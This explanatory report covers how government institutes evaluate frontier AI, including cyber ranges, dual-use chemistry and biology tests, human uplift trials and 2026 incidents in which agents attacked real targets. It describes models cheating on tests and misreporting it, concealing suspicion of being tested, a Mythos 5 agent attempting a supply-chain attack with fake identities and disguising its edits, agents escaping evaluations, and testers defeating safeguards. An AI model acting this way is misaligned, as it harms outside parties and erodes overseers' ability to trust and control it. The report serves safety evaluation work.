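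The same problem affects any claim about the best a model can do. On The Last Ones, models were still making progress when they reached 100 million tokens, and UK AISI used a fairly simple agent for its narrow tasks. A developer or a criminal group with better software and a larger budget might get more out of the same model. So a capability score obtained under test conditions is usually a lower limit on what the model can do.

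### A network without a planted weakness

UK AISI's newest evidence on cyber progress, published on 1 December 2026, comes from a harder test range, not a new estimate of the doubling time. In an earlier range, The Last Ones, the designers planted vulnerabilities for the model to find. The new range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted route, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

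The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research systems with single sign-on, protected internal traffic and automated security software on the machines. A model started with network access but no login details, and had to take control of the Windows systems in the research section by recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password.

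Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its runs, excluding one that an infrastructure fault cut short. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The 95% intervals for the two Astra models' success rates start at about 74% and 72%, so these results are much clearer than those on The Last Ones. Still, a dozen successful runs can't rule out a failure rate of one in five.

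GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had spent five months building the range and had wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

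How the models solved it may matter more than their score. They formed hypotheses about the systems, devised experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. A model that can do such research relies less on weaknesses that someone has already described.

A misconfigured router made the task easier than intended. It let the models disguise their connections as internal, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the error alone doesn't explain the Astra models' success. But the test did not show that the Astra models could have broken in from outside. UK AISI plans to correct the router error and test models starting both inside and outside the network.

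The institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for this range, since the models might do better with a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent. But they could do worse against real companies, because the range had no security team to respond to the attack. The testers had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and disabled the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.

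Real networks can also be easier to attack than the simulated one, which had no employees to trick and no old systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the simulated network may be more secure than many live company networks. The simulated company also ran everything on its own premises, while most organisations now rely partly on cloud services, which may be harder or easier to break into.

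Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help, given the weak security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

A private test of one of the same models had more mixed results. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed the other 140, so its perfect record on Zero Energy doesn't mean it could break into almost any system.

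In all these tests, people told the models to attack, so a success is not evidence that a model would attack anyone unprompted.

### Chinese open-weight models

In September 2025, CAISI used similar tests to compare models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading American ones. It judged that the DeepSeek models performed worse and were considerably easier to hijack or jailbreak.

In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with other models on ExploitBench, which gives a model a vulnerability and tests whether it can write a complete exploit. ExploitBench is a narrower test than a cyber range, because the model doesn't have to find the vulnerability or plan a long attack. The assessment was published on 23 July, before the model's weights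 were due to be released at the end of the month, which may be why the two bodies called it preliminary.

One reason for caution about such comparisons is that CAISI's remit includes protecting American technology from burdensome rules abroad, so it has an interest in results that favour American models. Its measurements may still be correct, but this interest makes a second tester valuable.

A comparison of safeguards depends heavily on what the testers compare. A closed model's developer can surround it with filters, while an open-weight model has only its trained resistance to misuse. Testing the closed model with its filters on accurately reflects the choice facing an attacker, but it can make the open model's training look worse than it is. To compare the training alone, a tester would have to remove the closed model's filters first.

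In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI matched each open model with the earlier closed model it most resembled, then counted the months between their releases. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of February. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The institute concluded that leading open models were four to seven months behind on cyber, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

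The conclusion fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other model in the study. V4-Pro was five months behind on narrow tasks. But on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models for cyber even then, so it was more than seven months behind on that range.

UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. The results also don't show whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

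Cost can matter to an attacker as much as peak ability. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help on easier targets but would achieve little if V4-Pro always got stuck at the same step.

Safeguards barely interfered with these tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

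A newer estimate gives a similar gap. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from several cyber benchmarks into an index. The best open model on this index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The NCSC expects open models with cyber abilities like Astra's to become available during 2027, a forecast that assumes the gap will stay about the same. UK AISI had cautioned in its own comparison that past gaps could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

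### Chemistry scores and harm

Tests in chemistry and biology measure danger less directly than cyber tests do. In a cyber test, a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. It can't make a chemical weapon by answering questions, so testers measure whether it knows things that would help a person make one and whether it will share them.

Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISSI. FedScoop reports that the models typically answered about half of the questions correctly and that the best reached roughly 67%. Because the benchmark has 600 questions, the margin of error on that top score is about four percentage points either way, far smaller than the margin on ten runs of a cyber range.

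The score is precise but hard to interpret without knowing how a professional chemist, or a novice with a search engine, would do on the same questions. Even a comparison with humans can mislead. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that all the frontier models tested did significantly better than human experts on an earlier test of chemical-weapons knowledge. The experts scored 43.3%, probably because many of the questions were outside their own specialities. A model can outscore them through broader knowledge without being better at laboratory work.

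Suppose a procedure required five separate answers, and a model had a 67% chance of getting each one right. If the errors were independent, the model would get all five right about 14% of the time. A model with a 50% chance on each would do so about 3% of the time. A skilled chemist might notice and correct a wrong answer, while a novice might not know which answer was wrong. The same score could therefore mean different amounts of help for different people.

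On safeguards, Scale found that the models often rated the seriousness of a question's potential for misuse differently from experts. Even when they identified that an answer might be misused, they usually gave one.

That isn't necessarily a failure, because many of the questions have good uses and a model that refused them all would be little help to working chemists. More worryingly, Scale's Madhu Sehwag said the researchers did not find the pattern they expected, in which models would refuse more often when a question was risky and had little benefit, and answer more often when it was useful.

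Earlier tests had found weak safeguards even against openly harmful requests. The 2025 analysis reported that DeepSeek-V3 refused only 3.3% of the questions in one set of dangerous chemical questions. But refusal rates varied greatly with the questions. On a different set, even Qwen-2.5-7b-instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 31.1%, which the analysis still described as low. Readers therefore can't judge much about a model from a single refusal rate unless they know what the testers asked.

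Many biology test questions, like UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks, have become too easy for the models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, and found that many of the tasks no longer helped to distinguish one model from another. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter most for real-world risks.

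An average over a whole benchmark can hide such a change. Suppose a test has 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones. The old model answers all the easy questions and one hard one, while the new model answers all the easy questions and six hard ones. The overall score rises only from 91% to 96%, although the new model answers six times as many of the questions that matter. Testers who set a threshold on the average score might miss the change, so they need to report scores on the hard questions separately. The NSA faces a similar choice with the classified cyber benchmark it uses under Executive Order 14409.

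## Trials with human participants

A model can do well on a hard biology test and still be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reported that models exceeded the institute's baseline of human experts by up to 60% on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. But experts usually write the questions in such tests. A novice has to work out what to ask and then carry out the instructions by hand, and benchmarks like DualChem don't measure whether they can.

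### How an uplift trial works

To measure uplift directly, researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they have in mind and randomly split them into two groups, only one of which gets an AI model. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, calls the other group's condition the "status quo" and gives internet access as an example.

If participants could choose their own group, those with more technical skill might choose the AI group and do better for reasons unrelated to the AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in qualities that nobody measured. Some differences remain by chance, but they tend to shrink as the groups grow.

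The researchers should also decide on the task and the main outcome before the trial starts. If they measured 20 unrelated outcomes and AI affected none of them, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one looked like a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. Naming the main outcome in advance stops researchers from choosing the most striking result afterwards.

Participants obviously know whether they have a chatbot, but the people who assess their work don't have to.

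### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 novices around Boston, defined as people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the right supplies themselves. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

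The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, but the researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. The 77 in the AI group could use the same websites and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous answers. Everyone took a four-hour class on using AI before being randomly assigned to a group.

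The main outcome was completing three core tasks. The table also shows one of those tasks, cell culture, which produced the strongest evidence of a benefit. "Regular attenders" are people who came to at least 35 sessions, with rare exceptions. The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
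| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

On the main outcome, one fewer person succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. Two more successes with AI would have put that group ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

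The cell culture result for regular attenders looks more convincing, but should be treated with some caution. Leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less alike, for example if struggling participants give up more readily in one group. The researchers also compared four individual tasks. Even if AI affected none of them, there would be up to a 19% chance of at least one result being statistically significant at the 5% level, assuming the results were independent.

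### What the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27% respectively. So few people finished that the trial could easily have failed to detect a useful amount of help from AI.

If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would have had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. The researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

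The comparison between the groups was inconclusive, but the trial counts against the forecast of a 27% success rate with AI. Four of 77 people succeeded, which would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 13%. The result is useful evidence about mid-2025 models under these conditions.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On the model's assumptions, there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps with such a task. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than not, but there is a real possibility that AI made no difference or hindered participants. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a clear result on the main outcome would have been.

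If an attacker had to complete three tasks in a row and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, the overall chance would nearly triple. In this trial, though, the AI group did worse at one of the three core tasks, and the estimated ratio for completing all three was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

There were also signs that AI helped with parts of the work. Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Those 21 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Like CAISI's partial scores for automated tests, these measures capture progress that a count of completed tasks would miss.

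The participants' experience helps explain why good models led to so few successes. In one core task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. AI users requested supplies sooner than the internet group but were about as likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words. Over the weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

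Some of the difficulty may have come from how people used the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But more use alone may not have helped, since people who used the models more didn't do significantly better at cell culture.

The researchers lowered the pass mark for one core task after the trial ended, because of limits in the experimental set-up. They did so before learning who was in which group, so it is unlikely that they meant to favour either result. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers whose members might welcome a finding of little uplift. The funders had no authority over the design, but each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Registering the main outcome in advance and not telling the assessors who was in which group were therefore important protections.

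A successful participant would still have been far from making a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and tested the tasks separately. The trial therefore doesn't show how much AI would help someone obtain supplies or combine the steps into a complete project.

### Why the result doesn't speak for 2026 models

For most of the trial, participants used models released before July 2025. They got GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. The researchers published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session.

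The mid-2025 finding that models gave novices little help may not hold for newer models. UK AISI's cyber tests showed that models can improve greatly within a year, although progress in hacking doesn't prove equal progress in teaching laboratory skills. Specialised biology tools have also improved, and people may have become better at using AI.

The same delay makes such a trial impractical as a pre-deployment test. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and two of the three developers released new models during that time. Governments could more realistically run such trials periodically to check whether their faster automated tests still predict how much help people get.

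### UK AISI's findings on novices

The findings in UK AISI's December 2025 report seem more worrying. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus than those using only the internet. Its internal studies also found that novices with AI access could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

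The results differ mostly because the studies measured different outcomes. The fivefold figure is for writing a plan, while Hong and colleagues counted people who completed the practical work. A model can write most of a plan itself, but it can't give a novice the manual skill to carry it out or the judgement to see that an experiment is going wrong. UK AISI reported that specialists first judged AI-written protocols to be accurate in late 2024, and that laboratory work later confirmed they were feasible. These findings don't establish that a beginner can follow the protocols.

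The fivefold ratio is also hard to interpret without the success rates behind it. A rise from 2% to 10% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold, but the second would produce far more capable planners.

Novices' success with AI shows uplift only if similar novices fail more often without it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 42 of the 76 people in the internet group managed cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be much harder for beginners. Five people in the group completed all three core tasks.

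The size of the studies may also explain some of the disagreement. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies as rare, and as either short or limited to about ten people. One of their examples is a 2025 work by D'Cruz, which is probably the institute's report, since UK AISI lists Abby D'Cruz as the first contributor. If so, the report's laboratory studies were valuable early evidence but could not measure the size of an effect very precisely.

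The two sets of findings can both be right if mid-2025 models helped novices much more with planning than with practical work. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) includes the caveat that the institute's results come from controlled tests and not from real-world use. The same is true of the American trial.

### A trial of persuasion

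UK AISI has also helped run human trials on the risk of AI persuasion. With researchers at Oxford, it studied whether AI is more persuasive than human experts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) first found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people and elite competitive debaters. It then tested AI against 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5). This result is much clearer than the biology trial's.

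The researchers also tested whether the AI could get people to donate real money to charity, and it again outperformed the canvassers. Participants rated it higher on all seven persuasive methods the researchers had listed in advance, including giving concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

This differs from an uplift trial because the AI did the persuading itself. The researchers compared the AI with human experts, whereas Hong and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who didn't. The result is evidence that AI could replace a skilled persuader, but only indirect evidence of how much it would help one. The outcome measured was closer to the real-world one, though, because researchers can ethically let an AI persuade someone to donate to charity but can't let a participant make a dangerous virus.

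The text format probably put the canvassers at a disadvantage, because they couldn't use tone of voice, facial expression or other skills they had learned in person. All 19 also came from one firm. Persuasion also isn't always manipulation. If people gave money because the AI told them true and relevant facts, the same ability would be dangerous mainly if someone wanted to use it to mislead. Even so, the trial shows that a government body can measure social influence with some precision, which weakens the argument that such risks are too vague to test.

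### CAISSI's draft guidance

On 24 November 2026 CAISSI asked for public comments on its guidance for measuring uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) describes the guidance as an initial public draft and gives 22 February 2027 as the deadline for comments.

The centre had begun with automated tests. Early in 2026 it published a draft on benchmarks, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented as an effort to encourage consistent, voluntary practices among developers and testers. ExecutiveGov reported that the earlier draft described benchmarks as less suitable for evaluations that involve people.

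CAISI also uses "uplift" for harmless tasks, writing in March 2026 of measuring "workforce or productivity uplift" (NIST, 2026). The basic method is the same whether a trial concerns office work or an attack, but the result that matters may differ. An employer usually wants to know the average gain across its staff. A security agency may care more about whether AI enables one unusually able or persistent person to succeed, and a trial can miss that person even if it measures the average well.

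Choosing the participants is one of the harder problems for any guidance on uplift. Hong and colleagues paid their volunteers by the hour, and the volunteers could not study the tasks at home. A determined attacker might work for months and already have a biology degree. A trial with trained biologists would address that threat better, but its results would reveal little about complete beginners.

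Choosing a baseline is also difficult because the status quo changes. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines to create a group without AI. Suppose 4% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, 8% with last year's freely available model and 12% with a new one. The new model triples the success rate compared with the internet alone, but raises it by only half compared with the older model. The second comparison is more relevant to deciding whether to release the new model. But if testers used only that comparison, they could approve several modest increases in a row and overlook a large total. Adding a third group that uses the older model would let them make both comparisons.

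The same trial can produce very different headlines. "No significant difference" and "1.4 times as likely to succeed" both describe Hong and colleagues' results. To interpret such claims, readers need the number of successes in each group, the interval around the estimate and the size of effect that the trial could realistically have detected. They also need to know which analyses the researchers chose in advance and whether any pass marks changed. Researchers can publish all of this for a biosecurity trial without revealing the laboratory methods.

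## Tests of how models behave, and incidents outside the test

Behaviour tests look for actions that nobody asked the model to take, unlike capability tests and uplift trials, which start from a request. UK AISI had been running behaviour tests for some time, but they became much more urgent in July 2026, when AI agents attacked real organisations during cyber evaluations, one of which was the institute's own.

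### Giving a model the chance to overstep

A behaviour test needs a task, a rule, a tempting way to break the rule and a way to detect whether the model does so. If the task is easy, the model has no reason to break the rule. If the rule is vague, a model that breaks it may have misread its instructions, but a very explicit rule may reveal to the model what the tester is looking for.

UK AISI now checks its ordinary cyber tests for cheating, which it defines as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the task's goal. On 21 July 2026 it announced that every model it had checked had tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The true rates may be higher because the institute's automated monitor could have missed cases. Cheating also distorts capability scores, since a model that exploits a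 flaw in a test can appear to have solved a hard problem.

Asking the models what they had done was not a reliable check. The Decoder reports that the models described their conduct as wrong in fewer than half of cases and often presented prohibited actions as permitted. AISI found that their written reasoning often left out the cheating too, so testers have to examine the actions themselves.

A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic's researchers used interpretability tools to examine Mythos Preview's internal activity. The tools indicated that in about 29% of transcripts the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

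Suppose a model oversteps in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and in 2% when it does. If it recognises 29% of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 7.7%. If it recognises 90% of them, they will measure 2.8%, although the model's behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed. Tests can also overstate the rate, because a model that treats its targets as imaginary may attack them more freely.

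Hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one human operator and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### 122 runs with live internet access

UK AISI's most revealing study of model behaviour was designed to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It took place between 25 and 28 July 2026 and used seven models and 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some of the agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet instead of the simulated networks.

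The institute had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with attacks. The instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, according to OpenAI, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

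The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **10** | **19** |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people use. It proposed malicious code to a public project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

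The rate of nine in 43 runs, about 21%, isn't a good estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs also weren't independent, because that agent left public messages and accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

The set-up also encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it had to go outside the intended scope to solve the task. The blogger Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. That is fair criticism of the precautions, but the set-up doesn't fully explain the result. Some agents overstepped even when they could have solved the task properly, and five of the seven models never overstepped, although some of those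 may have been less capable.

UK AISI's analysis gave mixed results, so it could not tell when the agents were treating their targets as real. It published a further investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in October. It was more certain that no agent had escaped its sandbox, because the institute had opened the internet connection itself.

### The simulated supply-chain attack

After the July incident, the institute built a simulation to study the same behaviour more safely, with imitation internet targets and no connection to live systems. It tested GPT-6 Astra there before the model's public release. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model first received a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. The model could then continue within the rules or look for a way around them.

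GPT-5.5 never carried out a complete supply-chain attack that nobody had requested. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The institute had again switched off the cyber classifiers. Even after it rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack.

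Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking was an improvement, but no reply refused permission, so the test did not show whether Astra would accept a refusal.

Starting each run with a summary of failed attempts makes the test efficient because the model is more likely to overstep at that point. For the same reason, 29.2% isn't the rate for ordinary cyber work. If one ordinary run in 20 reached a similar point, and the model overstepped nowhere else, the overall rate would be about 1.5%.

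The models' completion rates depend on both their willingness to attack and their ability to succeed. If Astra and Sol each tried the attack in 40% of runs, but Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, their completion rates would be about 29% and 6% despite equal willingness. UK AISI found that Astra also carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models, which suggests that skill does not fully explain the difference. But GPT-5.5's score of zero may be partly due to its weaker hacking ability.

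OpenAI's own test results were more favourable. The OpenAI system card describes Astra as better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI also reported that Astra was significantly less likely to take harmful, unapproved actions in realistic browsing and office environments. Both sets of results could be right, because a model might behave better in everyday work and worse on a difficult hacking task after several failures. A customer who wants help with office work may care more about OpenAI's tests, while the institute's result is more relevant to a company running cyber evaluations.

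Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI included outside findings about the simulated attacks in its system card but left them out of its launch announcement. Punto Informatico reports that OpenAI later suspended the launch of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over this kind of behaviour.

The institute said the study's main limitation was that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently as a result. Partly because of the July incident, the institute still thought Astra might attempt such an attack in the real world.

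### What the results mean for released models

The public can't use these models in the form the institute tested. OpenAI's standard safeguards should block the kind of attack Astra carried out, and UK AISI had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The measured rates therefore don't apply to released versions. A tester would have to repeat the runs with the safeguards on to find out how often an attack gets through.

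But a classifier only blocks an action, and the model may still attempt it. If the classifier misses the attempt or someone gets around it, the model's own restraint matters again. Cyber classifiers may also do little to stop other kinds of overstepping, such as an agent spending money without permission. UK AISI suggested that sandboxing and monitoring may also be needed, but warned that both could become less reliable as models improve.

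Developers and trusted testers also use models with safeguards off, often with powerful tools and for long periods. The institute's results therefore come from conditions close to those in which these users normally work.

### Government tests of safeguards

Since 2025 the British and American bodies have also tested the safeguards on OpenAI and Anthropic products and found weaknesses that the companies then fixed.

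OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case from July 2025 involving ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI received early access to the product and later examined the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of a user's session. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers and learned that they were dangerous only after further work, so a short test might have reached the wrong conclusion.

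UK AISI worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse and described its similar collaboration with Anthropic in September 2025. By December its testers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they had tried. They needed minutes to find a general method of defeating one model's safety rules but several hours for a later model, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. This suggests the repairs and other improvements helped. But in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique for finding such methods, so the time a human tester needs may soon be a poor guide to security.

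Strong safeguards can also hinder defenders. Axios reported that restrictions on leading American models hampered Hugging Face when it tried to analyse an attack on its systems in July 2026, so the company turned to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2.

### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI's agents carried out that attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in in July, and OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had broken out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation. In one respect, this is stronger evidence about behaviour than the UK AISI incident, because the agents had to get past a barrier to reach the outside world.

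Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. It has since counted four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A model that has been told this may not recognise the harm it is doing when it attacks a live system, so these incidents are better evidence of careless testing than of a model's willingness to attack real organisations.

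To look for more cases, Anthropic searched its records for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged. It found no other incident of similar or greater severity. An outside check would be useful because Anthropic was using its own model to look for misconduct by its own models.

A second testing organisation disclosed incidents in August, on the same day as UK AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal.

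In December a co-founder of the security company Mitiga wrote in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October, about half of which had reached an outside party. His own count was more than 80. He sells security products, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but the gap also shows how much the counts depend on what companies notice, disclose and classify as separate events.

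The incidents don't show how often agents overstep, because nobody has published the total number of comparable runs, and a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. But they do establish that agents can cause real breaches without anyone asking them to attack those victims. Before July, testers had to infer this mostly from simulations.

### Whether government testing could have caught it

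UK AISI had studied several parts of the problem before July. In March 2026 it released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of their test environments. In April it published work on whether models would sabotage safety research and on which circumstances make them more or less likely to act against users' intentions. It published its cheating study four days before its own runs began to go wrong. CAISI's 2025 remit, by contrast, did not mention loss of control.

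In December 2025 the institute had reported early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and none of the models it had tested had behaved harmfully of their own accord. Seven months later, that finding was out of date. The institute had the evidence to see the danger, but it admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not revisited the decision quickly enough as models improved.

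A government behaviour test could have warned OpenAI and Anthropic that their models were inclined to overstep. It probably couldn't have prevented the break-ins on its own, because they happened during private evaluations and depended on how the companies and their partners had set them up. Inspecting the test environments would have been more useful. All four of Anthropic's incidents required a connection that was not supposed to exist, and a simple check before the runs might have found it. UK AISI does some related work by attacking the internal monitors that developers use to supervise their models.

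Short tests also miss rare behaviour. If a model takes a dangerous action once in 1,000 runs, 122 independent runs have only about an 11% chance of revealing it. A developer that runs the model a million times should expect about 1,000 such actions.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before using it more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only during later monitored use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* therefore argues that controls should rely mainly on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated approval, with tests before release as one part. The July incidents support this view and also suggest that monitoring should start before any test with dangerous tools.

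### When the test is the source of harm

After July, people judging a safety test have to consider what it might damage as well as what it finds. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in a government experiment, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be a target in OpenAI's experiment. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm from its own incident, but it acknowledged that the outcome was sometimes close and had depended on human vigilance. Its security team noticed the activity through general monitoring three days after it began, then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

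Governments still have reason to run such tests. Without them, the same behaviour might first appear in a customer's system, where fewer people would be watching. But this behaviour weakens the assumption that more realistic tests are always better. Live internet access makes a cyber test more realistic but puts strangers at risk. A closed simulation protects them, but the model is more likely to recognise it as a test.

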